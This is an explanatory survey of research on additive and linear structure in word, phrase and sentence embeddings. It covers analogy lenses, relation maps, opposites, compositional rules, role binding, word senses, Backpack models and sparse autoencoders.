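For capital cities, accuracy was 80% with the concept lens and 47% on the raw vectors. The concept lens did about as well as the model itself did when answering after five worked examples. A "token lens" built from the token heads also improved accuracy on changes of spelling. On analogies such as code–coding and dance–dancing, Feucht and colleagues report about 80% with this lens and 30% without it. A lens made from all the model's attention heads did worse on most tasks, though not on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives.

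The vectors have 4,096 dimensions, but the lenses worked equally well when Feucht and colleagues kept only their 256 strongest. This suggests that the sum holds only in part of the space. If the four raw vectors miss a parallelogram by an error vector e, applying the lens L changes the error to Le, which is small if L removes most of e. The arithmetic then recovers the part of the "Beijing" vector that the lens keeps, but not the full vector. The relevant part of the space also differs between meaning and spelling, so a researcher has to know which of the two a relation involves before choosing the lens.

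The 80% score is not directly comparable with the older ones. Feucht and colleagues made the test easier by searching only among the words in each task, but harder by allowing the input words as answers, and many of the errors were input words. The method still failed on some relations, including the one between national parks and their locations.

Results for currencies were much worse without the opening phrase "You will have to pay in", possibly because a word such as "real" is hard to recognise as a currency by itself. The context had therefore already selected a sense before the arithmetic began. Every word in a task followed the same opening phrase, so the experiment can't show whether a difference vector from one sentence would still work in another.

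This test also cannot establish that the model uses these differences. A parallelogram is a regularity across pairs of words, and the researchers subtracted the vectors themselves, without changing the model's computation. Feucht and colleagues do point to earlier work in which late layers of GPT-2 Medium produce a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" when added. They speculate that it may be the same kind of vector as their "Athens" minus "Greece".

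Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied the model's own computation more directly, but with a looser idea of linearity. For a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", they approximated the step from the subject's vector s to the answer's vector o by

o ≈ Ws + b

where one matrix W and one vector b, estimated from eight examples, have to serve the whole relation. Adding a difference vector is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged, so a relation can be linear in this sense without forming parallelograms. To test the map, they used it to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet".

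Across about two dozen factual relations, the success rate of such edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the paired words appeared together in the training text. Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B, no matter how early in training this happened. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time, so a model can answer correctly about a relation that no single linear map captures well.

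This seems to conflict with the finding by Korchinski and colleagues that word analogies work almost as well without the co-occurrence counts for the relation's own pairs. The kind of relation may explain the difference. Gender affects the words around thousands of nouns, while little besides text about Arcturus could link that star to the constellation Boötes. The evidence from Merullo and colleagues is also correlational, so co-occurrence may be a proxy for something else, such as how widely known the facts are.

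### Opposites

Opposites are hard to capture with vector arithmetic. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" are close together because the words appear in similar contexts, such as descriptions of weather, food and baths. Also, no single vector can turn every word into its opposite. If adding v did this, then hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot. Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. Feucht and colleagues expected their arithmetic to do badly on opposites for this reason. A fixed difference can work only if every pair runs in the same order, for example from the plain word to the one with "un-".

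*Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces* (Rothe and Schütze, 2016) avoids the problem by changing the sign of one part of the vector. It uses lists of positive and negative words to learn a rotation of the word2vec space that concentrates polarity (how positive or negative a word is) in a single dimension. Suppose that after the rotation "hate" is (−3, 5, 2), where the first number is polarity. Flipping the sign of that number gives (3, 5, 2), which should be near "love", and flipping it again gives "hate". Setting the number to zero gives (0, 5, 2), which should be near a neutral word with otherwise the same meaning.

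Rothe and Schütze used distances between words, both along the polarity dimension and in the rest of the space, to tell antonyms from synonyms. Their method found 88% of the antonyms in a test set, against 58% for an earlier method, with nearly the same precision. The polarity dimension also ordered words between two extremes roughly as a thesaurus does, with an average correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.84 for the range from "beautiful" to "ugly" but only 0.13 for "fat" to "skinny", presumably because polarity separates opposites only when one is good and the other bad, and "fat" and "skinny" are both negative.

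Their example of a neutral word for "greasy" is "oleaginous", which is neutral when it describes seeds but insulting when it describes a person. A fixed vector has to average over both uses, so the result of such a subtraction can be uncertain. Polarity also varied with the source of the text. Vectors from Twitter placed "politician" among more negative words than vectors from news did.

In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) concludes from earlier studies that no simple direction for antonymy seems to exist. Luisto quotes a definition according to which antonyms share all their contextually relevant properties but one. That property is temperature for "hot" and "cold" but wealth for "rich" and "poor", so there's little reason to expect the difference vectors of such pairs to be parallel.

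His own experiments used difference vectors from five embedding models, including word2vec, BERT and two models from OpenAI. On words absent from the training pairs, a linear classifier distinguished antonyms from synonyms about half the time, no better than guessing. A small neural network was right 64–85% of the time. The difference vectors therefore contain information about antonymy, but not in a form that a linear classifier can use. This alone doesn't rule out a common axis. If the order of the words in a pair is arbitrary, their difference may point either way along the axis, and a linear classifier that gives a high score to v gives a low score to −v.

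Luisto also projected the difference vectors onto a plane with a method called UMAP, and antonyms and synonyms formed distinct parts of a swirl in all five models. He can't explain the shape. It mostly disappeared when he measured distance by cosine similarity or used a different projection method, so it's unclear what it reveals about the original space.

### Rotation instead of subtraction

Flipping the polarity dimension is an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or mirrors a space without changing lengths or angles. Such a transformation changes different words by different amounts. If "dislike" has a polarity of −1 and "hate" has −3, the flip raises the first by 2 and the second by 6. The relation therefore follows a regular operation, but adding one fixed vector to every word cannot reproduce it.

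In *Rotate King to get Queen*, Ethayarajh (2019) tested whether orthogonal transformations could replace addition for the 14 relations of the 2013 benchmark. For each relation, he averaged the difference vectors, added the average to 2,000 random words and computed the orthogonal matrix that best reproduced this shift. With GloVe vectors, addition gave the right word 78% of the time, the orthogonal matrix 76%, and a matrix without the orthogonality requirement 80%.

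Accuracy on opposites such as likely–unlikely rose from 52% with addition to 62% with the orthogonal matrix, a difference of only three words, since there are 29 such pairs. Because the matrices score about as well as addition, a good score for addition is weak evidence against the alternatives. But their accuracy doesn't show that gender or opposition is a rotation, since Ethayarajh fitted them to imitate addition.

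Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, applied rotation to the vectors of whole sentences in seven languages. Many models scale sentence vectors to length 1, so the vectors lie on a sphere, and adding a fixed vector moves them off it. Their method rotates each plain sentence's vector to a common reference point, averages the steps from that point to the negated versions, and rotates the average step back to the position of a new sentence. Across three models, the predicted vectors for negated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with the actual vectors.

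Averaging the ordinary difference vectors worked almost as well as rotation. Both methods scored 0.97 on pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, and averaging scored 0.83 against rotation's 0.84 on pairs that differ in meaning. High scores are easier to reach for both methods because a sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their vectors are probably close before any transformation.

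## Tests that build phrases and sentences from word vectors

Errors can cancel in an analogy, so a more direct test of addition is to combine the vectors for "red" and "ball" and compare the result with a model's vector for the whole phrase "red ball". Addition is only one possible rule for combining them.

### Rules for combining vectors

Let u and v be the vectors of the first and second word, and p the predicted vector of the phrase. The classic rules are:

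- Addition: p = u + v
- Weighted addition: p = αu + βv, with the same two numbers α and β for every phrase
- Multiplication: pᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, entry by entry
- Adjective as matrix: p = Av, where each adjective has its own matrix A and the noun is a vector

Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata studied additive and multiplicative rules in 2008, and Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed the matrix rule in 2010. Multiplication makes sense for vectors of counts because an entry of the product is large only if both words often occur near the same context word. The product therefore keeps what the two words share.

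Like flipping the sign of a word's polarity, multiplying by a matrix can change different words by different amounts. If one entry records size and "small" halves it, "elephant" might go from 100 to 50 and "mouse" from 2 to 1. Adding a fixed vector can't do this. But if the entry recorded the logarithm of size, halving would mean subtracting log 2 from both, and "small" would be an ordinary direction. Whether an adjective can work by addition therefore depends partly on how the space encodes the property. The matrix rule also requires many more numbers per adjective, almost 17 million for vectors with 4,096 entries.

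### Compounds, real and invented

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested six rules on 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "turtleneck". They used four embedding models, which turn a text of any length into one vector: recent ones from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and the older BERT. Besides addition, weighted addition and multiplication, they tried:

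- Dilation, which stretches one vector towards the other: p = (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u
- Ridge regression, which fits p = Au + Bv + c, with the same matrices A and B and vector c for all compounds
- A small neural network

Ridge regression treats the first and second words differently, so unlike addition it can tell "houseboat" from "boathouse".

The table gives the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors. It also gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution of these similarities and that of 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as "hamstring" and "turtleneck". The divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is 0 when they are identical.

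| Embedding model | Cosine, addition | Cosine, ridge regression | Separation, addition | Separation, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 | 0.501 |

In the three newer models, plain addition averaged 0.772 and ridge regression 0.868. The neural network did no better than ridge regression in any of them. As expected, weighted addition and dilation scored almost the same as plain addition. Cosine similarity ignores length, so only the ratio of α to β matters in weighted addition, and the fitted ratios were all between 0.9 and 1.4. Dilation is also a weighted sum of u and v.

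When λ = 1, dilation gives a multiple of v, the vector for the second word alone. One of the searches for the best λ returned this value, with cosines of 0.75 for Google, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.49 for OpenAI. Most of the similarity therefore comes from the second word, and adding the first word raises it by about 0.1.

Multiplication failed everywhere, with cosines near zero in the newer models and −0.61 in BERT, probably because these vectors, unlike vectors of counts, have negative entries. Two negative entries give a positive product, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

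BERT had the highest cosine for addition but the lowest separation, because its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar. This happens when all the vectors in a space share a large component. For example, two unrelated words with the vectors (9, 1, 0) and (9, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.988, but without the shared 9 it would be 0. The strength of a cosine of 0.89 as evidence therefore depends on how similar unrelated vectors are in the same space.

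With one common way of computing the separation score, the highest possible value is about 0.833, so the newer models may have reached this maximum, where the score can no longer rank the rules. Random pairs are also an easy comparison. A harder test would check whether "book" plus "store" is closer to "bookstore" than to "bookshelf" or "drugstore".

Nagar and colleagues also made up 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". Addition predicted the vectors of these compounds slightly better than those of real ones (0.862 against 0.854 with Mistral's model). The researchers conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. But the models had presumably learned "zoo" and "dough" from that data, and they had little other information about a compound that wasn't in it.

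Addition again did well on 625 adjective–noun phrases with simple adjectives, such as "red ball" and "metal cup". In the Google and Mistral models, the vector for "red ball" was closer to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" than to the vector for "color of ball is red". That paraphrase means nearly the same as the phrase, so the similarity must reflect shared wording as well as shared meaning.

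### Comparing real labels with shuffled ones

*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-step test that includes a comparison with chance. The main data were 2,458 requests to a virtual assistant, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark has the labels "genre", "theater name" and "location".

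1. Check whether the labels and the sentence vectors are linearly related at all, by finding the combinations of labels and of vector entries that correlate most strongly.
2. Average the vectors of all sentences with the same set of labels, and leave one set out. Fit one vector per concept to the remaining averages, add up the vectors for the concepts in the missing set, and compare the sum with that set's actual average.

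They then repeated the test 100 times with the labels shuffled among the sentences. In the second step, the cosine similarity for SBERT, a model trained to represent sentences, was 0.78 with the real labels and 0.49 with shuffled ones. An OpenAI model had nearly the same scores. Llama 2 had the highest cosine similarity, 0.94, but the smallest gain over chance, because it scored 0.82 with shuffled labels. In all three models, the correct set of labels was among the five nearest to the sum 52–59% of the time, compared with 4–5% after shuffling.

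The problem with raw cosines is even clearer in BERT's scores before and after training. The untrained model scored 0.9884 with real labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones. After 20,000 training steps, the scores were 0.88 and 0.77. The raw cosine fell, but the evidence for additive structure grew because the gap between real and shuffled labels widened. Guo and colleagues conclude that this structure emerges during training rather than coming from the architecture.

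The results on their other measure are less clear. The correct set was among the five nearest 44% of the time before training and 48% after two million steps. Even an untrained network probably produces similar vectors for sentences that share words, so part of the fit may not depend on training.

They also report that additive structure declines abruptly in SBERT's last layer, where the cosine drops from 0.94 to 0.78. But the cosine for shuffled labels drops further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gain over chance more than doubles, and the rate of correct matches falls only from 62% to 59%.

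The labels in this test leave out much of a sentence's meaning. Newark and Paris both get the label "location", so a successful sum shows only that the request mentions some place. A test on word2vec used finer parts, such as "weight" plus "-y" plus "-ly" for "weightily". The average cosine was 0.44, which was higher than for shuffled data but left most of each vector unexplained.

### Words made from pieces

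Language models have to combine vectors whenever they split a word into several tokens. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, used 3,432 words that six models can represent either whole or as two pieces, such as "limit" and "li" + "mit". They combined the vectors of the two pieces and applied a rotation learned from 2,745 of the words. For the other 687, they checked whether the whole-word vector nearest to the result belonged to the right word.

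Addition beat multiplication and absolute difference in every model, but its success varied:

- In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2 it worked well through most of the layers.
- In Falcon and Qwen2.5 it worked in early layers but got worse in late ones.
- In Llama 3 and 3.1 it worked moderately well on the token embeddings and hardly at all after that.

The Llama models did much better in their middle layers when they read both pieces together and the researchers added the resulting contextual representations. This is weaker evidence for addition than it seems, because once the model has read "li", its vector at "mit" may already represent the whole word before the two vectors are added.

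Addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", than for root words such as "limit", as one would expect if meanings add. The successes on root words must have another source, such as spelling, because "li" and "mit" have no meanings that could add up to "limit".

### Word order

"The chef sees the linguist" and "The linguist sees the chef" have the same sum, as do the two sentences about Caesar and Gaul. Similarly, if one person in a story is angry and another is afraid, a sum of the two emotions does not show who feels which.

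Filler-role binding, which Paul Smolensky developed as the "tensor product representation" in 1990, solves this by joining each word (the filler) to its position (the role) before adding. The joining operation, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role, which gives a matrix. The sentence is the sum of these matrices:

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

For example, suppose the vectors are (1, 2) for "chef", (3, 1) for "linguist", (1, 1) for the subject role and (1, 0) for the object role. We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. "Chef" as subject gives a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and "linguist" as object gives one with the rows (3, 0) and (1, 0). Adding the two matrices gives the first line of this table.

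| Sentence | Plain sum | Rows of the bound sum | Subject recovered | Object recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef sees the linguist | (4, 3) | (4, 1), (3, 2) | (1, 2), chef | (3, 1), linguist |
| The linguist sees the chef | (4, 3) | (4, 3), (3, 1) | (3, 1), linguist | (1, 2), chef |

To recover the subject, we multiply the matrix by (0, 1), which has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. This picks out the second column. To recover the object, we multiply by (1, −1), which subtracts the second column from the first. This step is called unbinding, and it is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

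Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether trained models store sentences in this form. They flattened the matrix S into a list and applied a matrix W and a constant b, so that the predicted vector is W·S + b. This is equivalent to giving each role its own matrix:

p = M₁ chef + M₂ see + M₃ linguist + b

The prediction is still a sum, but each word's vector is multiplied by a matrix for its role before the addition. Ridge regression on compounds has the same form, with "first word" and "second word" as the roles.

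The data were 29,645 sentences of the form "the chef will see the linguist", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For the language models, Zhang and McCoy used the vector at the final full stop, which comes after the model has read the whole sentence. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation between sentence vectors that the formula reproduces:

| Type | Model | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | ModernBERT | 0.94 |
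| Embedding model | EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 |
| Embedding model | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 |
| Language model | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 |
| Language model | Qwen3-8B | 0.71 |
| Language model | OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 |

The fitted formula also explains why several other methods work on these vectors:

- *Analogies.* Replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject changes the prediction by M₁(lawyer − doctor), whatever the verb and object are. Differences computed this way solved analogies between sentences as well as differences between the models' own vectors did, or better.
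- *Probes.* Unbinding is a linear operation, so the formula yields a probe without any further training. On ModernBERT, such a probe identified the subject 90% of the time, against 99% for a trained one. On EmbeddingGemma both were nearly perfect.
- *Dictionaries.* A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. A dictionary built from the formula, with one direction for each pair of word and role, reproduced 96% of the variation on average, slightly less than trained dictionaries.

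Plain addition could preserve word order without any binding if "chef as subject" and "chef as object" were separate concepts, each with its own direction. Seeing "professor" only as an object would then reveal nothing about its direction as a subject. To test this, Zhang and McCoy refitted the formula without any sentences that had certain nouns as subject or certain others as object. For the embedding models, R² averaged 0.95 on sentences with the missing combinations and 0.97 on the rest. The models must therefore combine words and roles systematically, at least for these sentences.

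All the sentences follow one template, in which the subject is always the second word, so the experiment doesn't show whether the role is "subject" or "second word". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used more varied sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer." They trained a decoder to reconstruct each sentence from a language model's vector at the full stop, then gave it the formula's approximation of that vector instead. In all seven models they studied, roles based on position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked much better than roles based on grammar. The vector at the full stop seems to store mainly the order of the words.

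Grammar mattered more when GPT-OSS-20B had to do something with the sentence, such as turn it into the passive. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the sentence with approximations at every layer. With these approximations, the model performed almost as well as before when the roles described grammatical positions, such as "adjective modifying the object", but worse when the roles were simpler.

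They could also edit the structure. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. The model then responded as if the economists were polite. Edits that moved an adjective worked 98% of the time, and 31 kinds of edit across arithmetic, logic, code and language worked 90% of the time on average. Changing a word's role was much less successful when they edited only the vectors at that word, so the information about structure must be spread over several tokens.

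These sentences still come from a small artificial grammar, and the researchers have to supply the list of roles. A good fit doesn't show that the model uses exactly those roles, since a richer set can reproduce a simpler one. It also doesn't rule out other binding schemes, because the formula covers all the major ones as special cases.

### Adjectives that do not simply add

A red ball is red and is a ball, so the phrase "red ball" describes the overlap of two sets. Many adjectives work differently:

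- A skilful surgeon is skilful as a surgeon, but may be a terrible violinist.
- A small elephant is an animal, but not a small animal.
- An alleged thief may or may not be a thief.
- A fake gun is not a gun.

"Skilful" poses the same problem as word order. "Skilful surgeon" plus "violinist" has the same sum as "surgeon" plus "skilful violinist", so the sum doesn't show which skill the adjective describes. "Fake" is harder because it should remove the ability to shoot from "gun" and the ability to grow from "flower", while leaving the appearance of both mostly intact. No single vector removes only the right property from each noun, but a matrix could if the space separates appearance from function. Even "green" may need more than one fixed contribution, as philosophers argue using the example of leaves painted green.

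Good scores on phrases such as "red ball" don't show whether a method can handle adjectives like "fake". According to *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025), most earlier work on combining adjective and noun vectors, including that of Baroni and Zamparelli, does not discuss such adjectives. High cosine similarity would not be enough evidence either, because the sum of "fake" and "gun" could be very close to the vector for "fake gun" and still lead a probe to classify the object as a gun.

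A better test is to ask a model what follows from a phrase. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) asked 12 models questions such as whether "The alleged thief was arrested" implies "The thief was arrested". Scores ranged from 13 to 78 out of 100, and larger or instruction-tuned models often did worse. On questions like whether a small elephant is a small animal, scores were between 33 and 43. Five models scored exactly 33.33, the score for always giving the same answer when half the correct answers are "yes". The models have 2 to 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

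Linear probes on the same models' internal vectors did better than chance throughout and usually did best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models represent how adjectives and nouns combine but don't reliably use this information. The probes may have learned something simpler, though. The first kind of question had 4,481 training examples, from which a probe could learn that sentences with "alleged" usually get the answer "no", without any information about how "alleged" changes "thief". The experiment also doesn't show whether the models use what the probes detect, as the researchers acknowledge.

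### Idioms and opaque compounds

The meaning of an idiom does not follow from the usual meanings of its words. Guo and colleagues name "hot dog", "give up" and sarcastic praise as cases that addition can't handle, though their experiments don't test them. If models represent such expressions correctly, the sum of the word vectors should fit them worse than it fits phrases whose meanings do follow from their words.

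Nagar and colleagues found a weak tendency of this kind. For many of their compounds, people had rated how predictable the meaning was from the two parts. The correlation between these ratings and the fit of the sum was 0.28 for the Google model, 0.23 for OpenAI, 0.22 for Mistral and −0.11 for BERT. In the newer models, the sum therefore fits opaque compounds somewhat less well, but its fit is a poor guide to whether a particular compound is opaque.

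Dhar and colleagues tested the contrast with 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". A trenchcoat is a coat, while a turncoat is a traitor. They asked language models which of the two compounds in each set was closer in meaning to the base word, and accuracy ranged from 45% to 96% depending on the model. In the models' internal vectors, the base word was closer to the related compound more often than chance would predict. The test is small and covers only compounds, not longer idioms such as "kick the bucket".

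One traditional solution is to store an idiom as a unit. Word2vec did this by merging frequent phrases into single tokens, each with its own vector. A transformer could do something similar without a special token, by adding information about sausages to the vector at "dog" when the previous word is "hot". But "hot dog" can also describe a dog lying in the sun, so whether to add that information would depend on the rest of the sentence.

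## Breaking contextual representations into senses and features

Adding information about sausages to "dog" in some sentences and not in others is one way for a sum to take account of context. The directions dᵢ stay fixed, and the context changes only their weights:

h = Σ wᵢ(context) dᵢ

Alternatively, the directions themselves could change:

h = Σ wᵢ dᵢ(context)

The "royalty" direction that differed between history and chess texts was an example of this.

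The two formulas differ only if the number of directions is limited, because any set of vectors fits the first formula when the sum can use as many as it needs. For example, a shifting "royalty" direction can always be replaced with two fixed ones, "royalty in history" and "royalty in chess", with one set to zero in each text. A successful decomposition is therefore evidence for fixed directions only if it uses few directions or uses the same ones in many contexts.

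### Senses inside a fixed vector

The idea of a sum of senses is older than the transformer. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the word2vec or GloVe vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that its senses would have had as separate words:

tie ≈ α₁ tie₁ + α₂ tie₂ + α₃ tie₃

Here tie₁ might be the garment, tie₂ the drawn match and tie₃ the act of tying. Each weight is the share of the word's occurrences with that sense. The proof assumes a model of text in which a word's vector is a linear function of the average vector of the words around it. If 70% of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing, then 70% of that average comes from clothing contexts, and a linear function preserves these proportions.

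The result depends on this model. If word vectors reproduced PMI exactly, the senses would not combine in proportion to their frequency, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. In the earlier example, a tenth of the uses of "queen" were about bees, and the product of the vector "queen" minus "woman" and the context vector for "hive" was log 20, or about 3. The weighted sum of the two senses would give 0.1 × log 191, or about 0.5.

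To test how well the sum works, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and trained new vectors for them. With GloVe, the cosine similarity between the trained vector and the predicted sum averaged 0.91 for 1,000 pairs and 0.77 for 30,000 pairs, which cover about 90% of the vocabulary. For real ambiguous words, they built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72–0.76, compared with only about 0.1 between a random vector in 300 dimensions and the closest combination of three others.

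Recovering the senses from the vector alone is harder, because infinitely many sums give the same vector. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for about 2,000 directions, shared by the whole vocabulary, such that every word's vector is roughly a sum of at most five of them. One of the five for "tie" is close to "trousers" and "blouse", another to "scoreline" and "goalless", and another to "wires" and "cables". The last, close to "soprano" and "baritone", is a mistake, as the last one or two directions often are. The method did about as well as non-native English speakers at picking a word's true senses from a list of 20.

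### How much of a contextual vector is fixed

The vector for "tie" contains the sports sense even in a sentence about shirts, and contextual representations are supposed to fix this. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's representation varies between contexts in the early models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. For each word, he collected vectors from at least five different sentences and computed how much of their variance lies along a single direction. He subtracted the same figure for randomly chosen words, because all vectors in these models share a large component. On average, the result was below 5% in every layer of every model. Without the subtraction, it was about 30% in most layers of GPT-2.

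This does not mean that 95% of each vector comes from context. Variance is usually measured around the average, which is itself a good candidate for a fixed vector. For example, (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) all lie within six degrees of their average, (10, 0, 0), but once that average is subtracted, no single direction explains more than half of what remains. If Ethayarajh's calculation subtracts the average first, as this kind of analysis normally does, the 5% describes only the part of each vector that changes with context.

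He concludes that the models don't simply assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" support this, because their vectors are among the most variable even though the words aren't ambiguous in the way "bank" is. This is good evidence against a short list of senses per word, but not against fixed directions. If the vector at "the" also contains information about the topic and the likely next word, a large set of fixed directions with changing weights could produce the same variation.

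### Models built as sums of senses

One way to find out whether fixed directions are enough is to build a model that has nothing else. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every word 16 "sense vectors" that never change. The model's output at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector number ℓ of the word at position j. A separate transformer reads the text and sets the weights α, which can't be negative. The model predicts the next word directly from oᵢ, so a given sense vector always pushes the prediction the same way, and context only determines how strongly.

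The table compares the largest Backpack with an ordinary transformer the same size as the transformer that sets the Backpack's weights. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

| | Backpack | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 170 million | 124 million |
| Perplexity on web text | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Accuracy on words that depend on distant context | 37.5% | 34.9% |
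| Accuracy on grammar | 76.3% | 81.9% |

The Backpack predicts web text as well as a standard Transformer, but it needs more parameters, takes longer to train and does worse on grammar. It needs several vectors per word to predict well. In a smaller Backpack with less training, perplexity was 38.6 with one vector per word, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

Fixed directions are therefore enough for a language model of this size, but only because a full transformer interprets the context and sets the weights in the sum. Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection that a sum can't handle negation by saying that the transformer could recognise the negation and weight the senses accordingly. They did not test larger models, and they say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers.

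The sense vectors also don't match dictionary senses. One for "science" promotes "fiction", another "replication" and another "settled", words that tend to appear near "science" in its ordinary sense. For many professions, such as "nurse" and "CEO", one fixed vector, sense vector 10, holds much but not all of a gender stereotype. On average, the more likely of "he" and "she" was 4.34 times as probable as the other, and setting this vector to zero lowered the ratio to 2.88, where 1 would be unbiased.

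### Sparse autoencoders

Ordinary transformers don't come with a list of directions, so researchers have to look for one. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a descendant of the method that Arora and colleagues used. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, describe the standard version, which they apply to GPT-2's vectors of 768 entries with a dictionary of 24,576 directions:

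1. An encoder turns the activation x into a code f, with one number for each direction: f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
2. A decoder adds up the directions with these numbers as weights: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary.
3. Training adjusts both to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ over many activations.

The first term of this objective penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total size of the code's entries, which pushes most of them to zero. The directions have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce this penalty by making the directions longer and the entries smaller.

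In the toy space of finance and water, the vector at "bank" after one layer was (5, 3) in "savings bank" and (3, 5) in "river bank". Suppose the dictionary has the directions (0.71, 0.71) for the word "bank", (1, 0) for finance and (0, 1) for water. The encoder can compute the "finance" entry by subtracting the vector's second number from its first, and the "water" entry by subtracting the first from the second. To compute the "bank" entry, it can add the two numbers, multiply the sum by 0.71 and subtract 1.41.

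| Text | "Bank" | Finance | Water | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| savings bank | 4.24 | 2 | 0 | (3, 3) + (2, 0) = (5, 3) |
| river bank | 4.24 | 0 | 2 | (3, 3) + (0, 2) = (3, 5) |

This is the result that researchers hope for. One feature represents what the two uses share, and the others represent the sense.

### Splitting and absorption

The training objective does not necessarily prefer this code. Here are three dictionaries that reproduce (5, 3) exactly:

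| Dictionary | Code for "savings bank" | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| finance, water | 5, 3 | 8 |
| "bank", finance, water | 4.24, 2, 0 | 6.24 |
| "savings bank", "river bank" | 5.83, 0 | 5.83 |

The last dictionary has the lowest penalty because a straight line to a point is never longer than a route of several steps. Training therefore favors giving every common combination its own direction if the dictionary is large enough. Researchers use the term feature splitting for cases where a general feature breaks up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

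Absorption is a related problem. If the dictionary contains both "finance" and "savings bank", the sparsest code for "savings bank" uses only the second, so the "finance" feature is inactive even though the phrase is about finance. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described features that seemed to detect a word's first letter but did not activate on some words that had their own features.

Both problems make it hard to tell fixed directions from shifting ones. If a dictionary has separate entries for "savings bank" and "river bank", each entry is a fixed direction, but we would expect the same entries if the direction for "bank" shifted with context.

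### Do the features follow word senses?

Minegishi and colleagues tested this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, it has different meanings, such as an open space in one sentence and outer space in the other. An autoencoder is correct on a pair if the word's strongest feature is the same in both sentences when the meanings match and different when they don't. Chance accuracy is 50%.

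Their own autoencoders for the fourth layer of GPT-2 scored 60% with the smallest dictionary and 67% with one eight times as large, and doubling the size again did not help. A public autoencoder for GPT-2 scored 66%, but public ones for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B scored only 51% and 52%. In the public GPT-2 autoencoder, the strongest feature was the same for 94% of the pairs with matching meanings, but it differed for only 38% of the pairs with different meanings. It therefore seems to depend more on which word is present than on what the word means.

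But the test may be too strict. In the toy example, the strongest feature is "bank" in both phrases, so the autoencoder would fail the test even though its codes distinguish the two senses. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning. When they compared whole codes instead, the codes for different meanings were further apart than the model's own vectors. For "space", the strongest feature in the astronaut sentence promoted words such as "flight" and "gravity", while the strongest feature in the teeth sentence promoted "layout" and "vacated".

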